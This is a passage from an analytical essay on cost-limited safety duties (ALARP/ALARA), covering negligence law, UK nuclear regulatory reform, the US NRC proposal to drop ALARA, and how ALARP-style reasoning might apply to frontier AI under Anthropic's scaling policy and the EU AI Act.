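Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, blamed the Commission's tactics for its defeat. It argued mainly about liability after accidents, and it could not contest Britain's account of its own legal system. He also thought the result mattered little for prosecutions under the 1974 Act, because the defence hardly ever succeeds. He thought the detailed safety regulations raised a harder question. Where an EU directive required a precaution without mentioning practicability and Britain had added that qualification, a court might still have to read it narrowly. Britain has since left the EU, so the Commission cannot bring the challenge again.

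According to Stewart, Ireland kept the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefined it to match the directive's exception for unusual and unforeseeable events, apparently with the Commission's approval. Under that definition, an employer could argue gross disproportion to excuse failing to guard against a freak accident, but not to excuse leaving a familiar hazard uncontrolled. This limit would stop most attempts at reverse ALARP, because an industry's standard precautions usually address accidents it can foresee.

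### Custom in negligence law

In a negligence claim, an injured person has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. American courts often use a comparison from *United States v Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. In his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

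burden of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

This is a disproportion factor of 1, so in HSE's chemical plant example the company would have to spend at most a tenth of what ALARP could require. Hand decided, without putting figures into his formula, that somebody should have been aboard during working hours because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic.

Hand had already considered industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that tugs commonly went without radio receivers, and that the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. Hand ruled against the tug owners despite the custom, holding that a whole industry may be too slow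 to adopt a useful device and that the courts decide what reasonable care requires.

The law can therefore require more than an industry's customary precautions. In American negligence law, taking fewer precautions than is customary is evidence of negligence, but it is not conclusive. The company may respond with evidence, for example, that the customary precaution was not worth its cost.

Suppose tugs normally carry a second lookout, who costs $40,000 a year and prevents $25,000 of harm. A new collision alarm, which no tug has, would cost $10,000 a year and prevent $50,000 of harm. Whether a tug owner is liable for going without either one depends on how a court treats custom.

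| Treatment of custom | Second lookout | Collision alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's formula alone | The owner may drop it | The owner must fit it |
| Following custom is a complete defence | The owner is safe from claims if it keeps it | The owner may do without it |
| Custom is a floor but not a ceiling | The owner must keep it | The owner must fit it |

The last row combines *The T.J. Hooper* with a rule against using cost-benefit analysis to remove customary precautions, so the analysis can only add to them. HSE's good-practice rule works the same way, except that HSE first decides which customs deserve recognition. Without that step, the second lookout could be required merely because tugs have always carried one.

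### Who sees the analysis, and who can object?

Legislators can also allow the company to argue from cost but regulate how it makes the decision. They may require the company to disclose its analysis, submit the analysis to independent review, name the person responsible, or protect engineers who disagree.

The backfit rule includes some of these controls. The NRC must document its analysis, and its most senior manager or someone he designates must approve it. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called for a designated official to make these decisions based on documented analyses. These controls apply when the regulator wants to add a protection, but they would seem at least as useful when a company wants to remove one. The NRC's 1986 procedures let companies appeal at each stage but gave the public no chance to comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged this,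 but the court threw out the procedures along with the 1985 rule without deciding this issue.

Kierans and colleagues want companies to record how they traded risk against other goals, and why. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records can reduce a nuclear company's exposure to liability. Viscusi's experiment with mock jurors suggests that a frank analysis can increase that exposure. Neither the interviews nor the experiment shows whether keeping records prevents accidents. Record-keeping can also become a formality. Research on the Fukushima disaster, which Kierans and colleagues summarise, found that Japan's nuclear industry overlooked uncomfortable safety problems while formally complying with requirements.

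The evidence for independent review is better, though indirect. The ASSURANCE teams reached very different answers about the same ammonia store, and HSE's economic review found many weaknesses in the rail industry's case on train protection. Outsiders can evidently find errors and assumptions that a company's own analysts miss, but it is harder to show that companies then make safer decisions.

Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would, in part, let operators use their own risk calculations to show that a change needs no prior approval. The change could not raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident by more than a minimal amount, and operators would also have to consider safety margins and backup protections. This could free reviewers to concentrate on important changes, but it would also make it more important that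 somebody adds up the small increases in risk.

Section 27 of Australia's model Act requires a company's officers to personally exercise due diligence, which includes making sure that the company has and uses appropriate resources to control its risks. A director who approves a cut in safety spending therefore cannot leave the whole responsibility with the company. This should make directors ask more questions, but it may also encourage them to collect reassuring reports.

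Engineers who disagree need both protection from punishment and someone who will consider their objection. American law prohibits nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes a formal process that lets the NRC's own staff object while a decision is under review or after the agency has adopted a position. They use it about ten times a year at most, out of thousands of decisions.

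Objections made during a review used to take 59 business days to resolve. In March 2026 the NRC set a target of 11 to 15 days, and two trials averaged 7.5. The NRC also cut the target for objections to an established position from 135 days to between 11 and 21. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says the reviews will be just as thorough and that many of the disputes had little to do with safety. A quick answer helps an engineer who wants to stop a mistake, but the trials did not measure whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion. Staff make few formal objections, perhaps because they settle most disagreements informally, as the NRC encourages them to, or because they think a formal objection is not worth the trouble.

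The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Where cost is excluded | Where cost counts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear backfit rule | Adequate protection and compliance with existing rules | Improvements beyond these | The regulator: that substantial extra protection justifies the cost |
| US standards for toxic substances | Weighing cost against workers' health | Whether the industry can survive the standard | The regulator: that the standard is feasible |
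| EU medical-device law | Everywhere, on the strict reading | Disputed; perhaps through the state of the art | The manufacturer: that it has reduced risks as far as possible |
| Australia's section 18 | Until the company has assessed the risk and the available measures | At the end, under gross disproportion | The prosecution: that the company failed to do something reasonably practicable |
| Ireland's definition | Foreseeable, ordinary hazards | Unusual and unforeseeable events | The employer: that it could not reasonably have done more |
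| US negligence law | Nowhere | Throughout, with a factor of 1; custom is only evidence | The injured person: that the defendant was careless |
| Procedural controls | Nowhere | Throughout, but on the record and open to challenge | Whoever makes the decision: that the documented reasons support it |

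## Does the duty to keep reducing risk make nuclear power needlessly expensive?

Britain and the United States are changing the rules that make nuclear companies keep reducing risk. Reformers in both countries say the duty has no clear stopping point, so companies spend large sums on protection that makes almost nobody safer. The British proposals would relax ALARP and change how inspectors use good practice. The American proposal would abolish ALARA, the related principle that companies should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are below legal limits.

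Most of the British dispute is about protections that regulators expect companies to add, not ones that companies want to remove. It is therefore relevant to how much it costs to require companies to follow good practice without reopening whether it is justified. This requirement stops companies from arguing their way out of useful protections, but if standards rise without limit, companies will also have to buy protections that do no good.

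### How small a dose is worth reducing?

ALARA comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations shape British law. ONR considers ALARA broadly equivalent to ALARP. ALARA relies on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which every dose of radiation carries some risk and doubling the dose doubles the risk. If small doses were harmless, companies would have no reason to reduce them.

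Regulators measure doses in millisieverts (mSv). In the LNT model, each millisievert adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. The table applies this figure to doses from Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the final report of a taskforce that the British government created to speed up nuclear projects.

| Dose in one year | mSv | Added chance of a fatal cancer |
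|---|---|---|
| Legal limit for workers | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average in Cornwall, which has more natural radon gas | 8.3 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Average in Britain | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Legal limit for the public | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| ONR's objective for radiation workers | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| ONR's objective for people outside the site | 0.02 | 1 in a million |

ONR's objectives are the levels below which ONR thinks pressing for further reductions is not a good use of its inspectors' time. For the public, it started from HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, 1 in a million a year, and used the LNT model to convert this into an annual dose. That dose is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain already receives, and a quarter of what a passenger receives on a single transatlantic flight.

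Fingleton thinks this objective is far stricter than what society would call broadly acceptable. He points out that companies in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of up to 0.1 to 0.3 mSv, and that the ICRP warns against using very small doses to predict how many people will die.

These comparisons are not entirely fair. The Canadian and Japanese figures are ceilings for planning, while ONR's objective is the level below which its inspectors stop asking questions, and a country could sensibly have both. Natural radiation is also a poor guide to how much radiation a company may impose on its neighbours. HSE uses the same risk boundary of 1 in a million for other industries. Anyone who thinks 0.02 mSv is too strict must therefore either reject the LNT model at low doses or explain why nuclear power should have a looser boundary than a chemical plant.

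The objective for radiation workers looks even less extreme. Its risk of 1 in 20,000 a year is slightly higher than the death rate in British construction in 1999/2000, although cancer usually kills people much later in life than construction accidents do.

### How do standards ratchet upwards?

Fingleton says that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, requiring ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible. The best evidence for this is that, as ONR acknowledges, the nuclear inspectors lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Companies that reduced their doses therefore made the targets stricter for everyone, including plants where the same reduction would cost far more.

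The standard for good practice can rise in the same way. Inspectors look at the latest plant when deciding what counts as good practice, and the next developer treats their guidance as requirements. Fingleton blames companies as well as regulators. Some companies lack the engineers to justify a different approach, and some newcomers fear that arguing will damage their reputation with ONR. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to resist expensive requests.

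One of his examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its spent fuel pool is on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected. They cited Sizewell B's 30-centimetre limit on lifting as relevant good practice, although Sizewell B is a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included a second lifting system, a redesigned building and a ramp 230 metres long. According to Fingleton, these alternatives had grossly disproportionate costs and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken a lot of time and money.

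The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

In both cases, the existing rules produced the answer the reformers wanted. HSE's rule covers only *relevant* good practice, and the inspectors who cited Sizewell B seem to have been wrong about its relevance. Better training and a quick way to settle disagreements might fix much of the problem without changing the law. The reformers can reply that a right is of little use if it takes years to exercise. A developer paying for hundreds of engineers may find it cheaper to add a useless measure than to prove it useless.

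### The reactor filters

This may also have happened with another part of the same reactor. During approval, high-efficiency filters were added to the design to clean the air leaving the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton says the change was expensive and cut emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

If he means the limit for the public, the filters reduced a person's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives that much every 20 minutes. In the LNT model, it adds a 1 in 200 million chance of a fatal cancer. With UKOPA's £2.5 million for preventing a death, doubled because HSE doubles the value for cancer, avoiding this risk is worth 2.5p per person per year. Suppose 10,000 people each got the full reduction for 60 years:

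10,000 × 60 × £0.025 = £15,000

Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would not have to spend more than £150,000. Filters for two parts of a nuclear power station would probably cost much more, so ALARP would have let the developer refuse them. But if such filters were already relevant good practice, the developer could not have used this calculation, and the good-practice rule itself would have caused the waste.

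Fingleton does not say enough to tell which of these happened. He gives no price for the filters and does not say whether a regulator asked for them or the developer volunteered them, though he uses the case to illustrate companies adding controls rather than arguing. He also says he left out references to the evidence for his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. The dose figure seems to describe routine emissions, but filters on a fuel handling area might do more good if somebody dropped a fuel assembly, and the value of that protection would depend on how often such accidents happen. Without the price and an accident analysis, the case shows only how the duty could lead to waste.

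The lifting dispute and the filters also do not show how much ALARP adds to the price of a power station. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and considers regulation central to the industry's decline. But he also blames overlapping regulators, indecisive government departments, planning and environmental rules, and a lack of competition.

### What would the Review change?

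Three of Fingleton's 47 recommendations would change how ALARP works. Under one, the government, rather than regulators, would define what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. It would also direct ONR to presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise.

The duty now applies to risks of any size. The presumption would give companies a point at which they could stop reducing risk, which seems sensible for tiny routine doses. It would be less sensible where a low average risk hides the neglect of a cheap precaution, as when landlords skipped gas safety checks in the 1990s. In such cases, ONR would have to count the precaution's low cost as a compelling reason to set the presumption aside.

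Another recommendation would make duty-holders, rather than regulators, responsible for identifying relevant good practice, including practice from other dangerous industries such as oil and gas. This would make it harder for one unusual reactor to set the standard for all its successors. However, Fingleton also wants both sides to treat good practice as a "toolset" rather than as something the regulator expects. This would weaken the baseline, because a company could decide not to follow a particular practice. Companies would also have a reason to choose lenient comparisons, so inspectors would need the confidence to reject them.

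The most far-reaching proposal is to abolish the gross disproportion test. Fingleton argues that the case law is inconsistent and cites a Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. Under new regulations, a measure would only have to be proportionate. This would depend on the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

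This change is poorly suited to the problem Fingleton describes. He says that in practice the disproportion factor is 10 for a plant at the upper limit of risk but only 1 for a plant that already meets ONR's objective. His complaints about dose targets and filters concern very low risks, where there is little or no margin to abolish. The change would matter most near the upper limit. A company there must currently install a measure that costs £5 for every £1 of harm it prevents, but under the new test it could argue that the cost is out of proportion.

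Abolishing the margin would also make it easier to remove existing protections that go beyond good practice. Without it, the chemical company in the earlier example would have a plausible case for switching off its water curtain, which costs 3.3 times as much to run as the value of the harm it prevents. The change could affect other industries too, because Fingleton proposes to define proportionality for the Health and Safety at Work Act, which covers them all.

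Fingleton also wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more. He says most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative, and they often calculate the risk but not the cost. This is good advice for routine doses. A company can measure them and count the people exposed, so the main uncertainty is how much harm each millisievert does. It is riskier for rare accidents, where competent teams can disagree about the frequency by a factor of 100.

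Fingleton's best argument for taking cost seriously is that delay harms people too. One of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could generate about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year. If this replaced power from gas, it would avoid about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon and some harm to people's health. Regulators cannot count these benefits when they judge a single measure, but Fingleton thinks the government should consider them when it decides how much risk is tolerable. HSE agrees that this is a question for the government. The argument only supports relaxing requirements that delay power stations, so the government would need to know which ones do.

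### What has Britain done so far?

Industry and regulators had already agreed on some of this in *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, which the government published in November 2025. ("BAT" stands for best available techniques, the equivalent test for radioactive discharges.) The principles say that companies will mostly demonstrate ALARP by applying good practice. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, they also note that assessments of extremely unlikely events can pile one cautious assumption on another, and that people should understand how the result relates to the real risk of harm.

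The principles treat good practice as a way to save effort, while Fingleton describes it as a cause of waste. Both can be right, because a standard that fits the plant makes a long analysis unnecessary, but one that doesn't fit can lead to years of argument. ONR has set up a team to correct misunderstandings about good practice through workshops for inspectors and companies.

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to the time needed for legislation (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). ONR has since revised its guidance on safety cases to encourage shorter and clearer arguments. But the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory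 overhaul* (2026). Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

On 30 September 2026 ONR published a policy called "Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement". In its announcement, which appears alongside Wangmo's report, ONR emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it. The policy lists sources that inspectors may consider, from Approved Codes of Practice to standards in other countries and industries. ONR says the policy supports efficient regulation without lowering safety standards.

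The announcement mentions no new test for a duty-holder that wants to depart from a practice. ONR's October 2025 guide already treated good practice as policy rather than law, and required any alternative to be at least as good.

The main change therefore seems to be in emphasis. A company can quote the policy to an inspector who treats guidance as compulsory, and it has clearer support for borrowing a method from another industry. Hitachi-GE could have used the policy to argue that Sizewell B's lifting limit was not relevant, although the older guidance also allowed that argument.

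ONR's revision of its Safety Assessment Principles could matter more, because the principles contain the dose objectives. ONR consulted on the new version until 18 September and expects to publish it in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

### The American plan to abolish ALARA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", on 23 May 2025. It aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) orders the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the LNT model and ALARA, and to consider fixed radiation limits instead.

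According to Pillsbury's *NRC radiation framework revisions*, the Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without directly replacing it, citing economic and operational burdens among its reasons. The NRC's proposal followed on 15 July. Greenberg Traurig's *NRC proposes removing ALARA from radiation protection rules* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments, so the rule remained a proposal until at least then.

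The NRC would remove ALARA from all its regulations and adopt a "graded approach to dose management", in which companies take stronger protective measures as doses pass set thresholds. The proposal would make some dose limits more flexible, though their numbers would stay the same and the NRC says in its press release that the limits "remain unchanged". Workers could exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension, provided their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. The NRC could also grant case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public if the company had adequate controls.

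The NRC's main complaint is that nobody can tell when a company has done enough to satisfy ALARA. This makes it hard for companies to plan and lets inspectors enforce the principle selectively. Companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spend well above the value the NRC recommends. A worker at one plant may therefore get very expensive protection against a risk that another plant ignores. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered clarifying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but concluded that this would not solve these problems.

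The evidence on low doses is also weak. About 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers, the kinds that form tumours. If 10,000 people each receive an extra 10 mSv, the LNT model predicts 5 deaths on top of the roughly 2,000 expected anyway, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 40 either way. Studies of people exposed to such doses can therefore hardly show whether the 5 extra deaths occur.

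They also cannot show that the deaths are *not* real, and here the NRC's case is less convincing. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's finding that no alternative to the LNT model is ready for use in regulation. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the model. The petitions argued, among other things, that low doses are good for people, but the NRC found no compelling evidence for using this idea in regulation. It also explained then that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. The NRC says this is still true, and that the main problem is how people apply the standards.

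The NRC could respond to that problem by publicly promising not to ask companies to spend more than its existing recommended value for avoiding a given dose of radiation. This would address both the uncertainty and the excessive spending, while still requiring companies to take cheap precautions.

The NRC also treats uncertainty differently depending on whether the evidence favors stricter or looser rules. In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American scientific body, found that knowledge of radiation's effects had not changed enough to alter the recommended limits, except perhaps for the lens of the eye. Evidence was growing that lower doses than expected could damage the lens, and the council had recommended cutting the yearly limit for workers' eyes from 150 mSv to 50. The NRC calls these findings preliminary and leaves the limit alone, but it uses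 its doubts about the risk of cancer at low doses to help justify relaxing the rules.

### What is lost when nobody has to compare?

Reverse ALARP at least requires a company to compare costs and benefits before it removes a protection. If ALARA were abolished, a company that kept doses below the relevant thresholds would not have to make any comparison.

Suppose a portable shield costs $500 a year to use and spares each of ten maintenance workers 1 mSv a year. Under the LNT model, it prevents 0.0005 deaths a year. That benefit is worth about $4,550, nine times the cost, at the $9.1 million per death that American transport policy used in 2015. A company could not justify removing the shield under ALARP, or even under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the rules contained only dose limits, the company could stop using the shield as long as every worker stayed below the limit.

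The graded approach may prevent some of this. A practitioner writing to a mailing list for medical physicists, in *NRC rule changes*, reads the new guidance as including a cost-benefit analysis once doses reach certain trigger levels. On that reading, the duty to compare would disappear only below those levels, and the result for the ten workers would depend on where the NRC sets the levels.

The dose limits alone offer much weaker protection. The American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, two and a half times the British one. In 1990 the ICRP recommended a limit averaging 20 mSv a year, but the NRC did not adopt it. Under the LNT model, a year at 50 mSv gives a worker a 1 in 400 chance of a fatal cancer, which is two and a half times HSE's upper limit on risk for workers. American companies could operate under such a high limit partly because ALARA required them to stay below it where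 they reasonably could. Without ALARA, many would probably still keep doses low to protect their staff and avoid lawsuits, but they would have more freedom to let doses rise.

The good-practice rule cannot prevent any of this, because it restricts companies and here the regulator is changing the standard itself. The NRC relied on new research into the hazard when it stopped requiring hydrogen recombiners, but its case against ALARA relies much more on experience of how companies and inspectors have applied the principle.

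The NRC's own figures also suggest that ALARA is not a major reason for the cost of nuclear power. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the roughly 100 power reactors, each would save about $95,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the value of the electricity it sells. The NRC says it could not quantify every saving, and simpler designs for new reactors might save much more, but this estimate does not support the claim that abolishing ALARA will make nuclear power cheap.

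The NRC counts the savings in its summary of costs and benefits but gives no figure for harm from higher doses, saying only that exposure will stay within safe limits. If each death is valued at $9.1 million, about one extra death a year would cancel out the industry's savings. The LNT model predicts that many deaths if 100,000 workers each receive an average of 0.2 mSv more a year, less than the dose from three transatlantic flights. Doses may not rise by that much, or at all. But the NRC has no replacement for the LNT model, so it should at least estimate the harm the model predicts.

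### Is demand for AI distorting the analysis?

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the demand for electricity to run AI is skewing the analysis of nuclear safety. Official documents give them some support. The NRC lists global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as AI as one reason it must act urgently on radiation rules. Fingleton told the prime minister that Britain cannot be an AI superpower without leading in advanced nuclear technology.

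Neither point affects how much harm a dose of radiation does or how often a reactor will have an accident. But the need for electricity can reasonably affect the decision about how much risk society should tolerate in return for a benefit.

AI cannot have caused the complaints, because they predate the current demand for data centres. The NRC received the petitions against the LNT model in 2015, and the British inspectors tightened their dose targets in 2006. Fingleton also bases his case on climate change, energy security and defence. Demand for AI might help explain why the NRC moved from defending ALARA in 2021 to abolishing it in 2026, although the science had changed little. An order from a new president explains the change at least as well.

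The more realistic danger is that companies will use demand forecasts to calculate the cost of delay. Fingleton wants regulators to consider the impact of significant delays when they review a company's cost-benefit analysis. If a data centre is waiting for power, a safety measure that delays a reactor by six months will look extremely expensive. But the measure might protect people for 60 years, while the forecast may be wrong within five. The climate argument also weakens if the data centre would not have been built without the reactor, because the reactor then does not replace any gas.

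A government that wants to accept more risk in return for more electricity can do so openly by changing the level of risk it considers tolerable. Fingleton's proposal that ministers define this level would at least make them responsible for the choice. Voters could then see how much extra risk they were accepting and what they were getting for it, which they can't do if the demand for power is hidden in an estimate of what is reasonable.

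## Can the constraint work for frontier AI, where little practice is settled?

Nuclear companies and their regulators argue over standards that took decades to develop, but developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have few agreed standards. AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries, and some researchers want them to borrow the ALARP test too.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest ALARP as a way round this problem, since the developer might still release the model if the cost of further safeguards was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

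ALARP does not really solve this problem. If the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has infinite benefit, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate to that. The developer gets a usable answer only by putting a finite value on the harm, and that answer then depends on the probability of the harm. For example, if a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and an analyst values each death at UKOPA's £2.5 million, the harm is valued at £20 quadrillion before accounting for its probability.

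| How far a safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe | Benefit | Ceiling at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 trillion | £200 trillion |
| 1 in a million | £20 billion | £200 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £20 million | £200 million |

Nobody has the data to say which row describes a real safeguard. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates for one ammonia store differed by a factor of up to 14,000, even though the teams had records of burst pipes. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody would expose every member of the public to HSE's upper limit of risk, so the developer would have to rule out a risk that high before it could argue that a safeguard costs too much.

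Taking good practice as given avoids such calculations, but only where good practice exists. Feakins and colleagues say that in other fields, regulations and standards specify what companies must achieve, and that frontier AI has no equivalent yet. A developer following HSE's procedure would find little good practice to identify at the second step, and could then argue about the cost of almost everything.

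### What developers measure instead of risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how far AI developers have departed from the practice of older industries. The American aviation regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and they express them as capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards.

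For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. A developer can test whether a model meets this threshold, but the threshold does not describe how many people would try to make these weapons, how many would succeed or how many people the weapons would kill. The developer therefore cannot use it to calculate the benefit of a safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

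Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. Depending on the developer, the baseline may be human performance, its own previous model or competitors' models. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Small increases in risk also add up at a chemical plant, but in AI they may come from several companies.

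Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out safety margins. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy contains an early example. In 2024 the company reviewed its compliance and found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the policy's sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in the model. It explained that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, relied on rough predictions instead, and changed the policy to say so. Anthropic was right not to claim precision it lacked, but safety margins exist because of uncertainty, so a developer that cannot calculate one should normally assume a larger one.

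Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty, especially where the harms are hard to quantify. Their objection is weaker for some AI risks than for others. Researchers have already built nine models of cybersecurity risk, using estimates of how AI help changes each step of an attack. Losing control of an AI system has no comparable history. A developer could therefore make a credible cost-benefit argument about a filter against routine online crime long before it could make one about a safeguard against losing control.

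### Starting the safety case too late

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start too late. Developers and researchers typically use them to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found no unacceptable behaviour. In aerospace, an engine is safe because its makers took care over each decision from the design onwards, and tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

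A late start also distorts the cost of safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures and a disproportion factor of 10, that a developer could filter information about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data. The filter would cost £2 million before training and prevent £5 million of harm. Once the model is finished, the developer would have to retrain it at a cost of £100 million.

| When the developer considers the filter | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Result |
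|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | £2 million | 0.4 | The developer must use it |
| After training | £100 million | 20 | The developer may decline it |

Ireland's petroleum regulator does not accept this kind of argument from an operator that has missed something a good design process would normally include. An AI regulator would struggle to apply the same rule, because nobody has settled what a good design process for a frontier model includes.

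### The argument over Europe's AI Act

When EU legislators wrote the AI Act, they had to decide how much companies could consider cost when reducing risks. The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education, employment and policing. The European Commission's 2021 draft required companies to reduce the risks of these systems "as far as possible", a phrase also used in EU medical-device law.

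In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this wording would not work. It gave developers no point at which to stop adding safeguards, because it left out the exception in medical-device rules for safeguards that would worsen the balance between benefits and risks.

They also expected companies to keep considering cost in secret. When the Commission insisted on excluding economic considerations for medical devices, one trade publication advised manufacturers who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to do so in a separate document. A ban on cost arguments can therefore give companies a reason to hide their calculations, as the threat of punitive damages can in America.

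Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought that in practice companies would stop at the "state of the art", roughly what leading companies already do. They pointed out that Google had announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, so that OpenAI did not outcompete it. A legal standard that follows the leading companies can fall when competition leads them to accept more risk.

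They preferred the European Parliament's version, which would have let companies weigh costs and benefits openly, and they suggested ALARP as a possible "third way". They liked ALARP's bias towards caution and thought it suited AI because some AI risks are unlikely but very serious.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino's case for openness is persuasive. Their claim about grave, unlikely risks is weaker, because the ALARP ratio is least reliable for those risks. Many of the harms, such as being unfairly refused a job, also have no agreed price. They accept that companies would mostly have to make qualitative judgements, and they want regulators and the people affected to help make them.

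The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, borrows from both sides.

| Version | How far the company must reduce the risk | What it must show about the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft (2021) | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament's amendments (2023) | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

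The final wording resembles the American feasibility rule on toxic substances at work. The word "reasonably" remains in another paragraph, which limits the whole article to risks that a company may reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A company arguing from cost will probably rely on that paragraph, or on another that calls for "an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements. Neither paragraph mentions gross disproportion. The article also does not specify who must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it omits the Parliament's proposal to involve outside experts and stakeholders.

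Courts will not test this wording for some time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### A code that takes the state of the art as given

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply with it. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security is closer to the British rule on good practice than Article 9 is.

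Companies that sign the code recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. If a company can show that a more efficient method is at least as safe, that method counts under the code as an advance in the state of the art, which others should consider adopting. This is close to HSE's rule on substitutes for good practice. The code is most specific about security. A company may depart from certain listed protections against theft and unauthorised access only if it uses others that achieve the same objectives.

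The code also does not let a company use cost to justify an unacceptable risk. The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards.

However, the company writes its own definition of "acceptable". It must set measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, and explain why those tiers are adequate. A company could set its tiers high enough that its next model passes without new safeguards. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, sees the company's full reasoning and can challenge it, but the code has no equivalent of HSE's numerical limits.

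The code also exempts a model from its security duties if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it also means that one company can end the security duties for every weaker model in the industry by publishing a powerful model.

### Promises that depend on competitors

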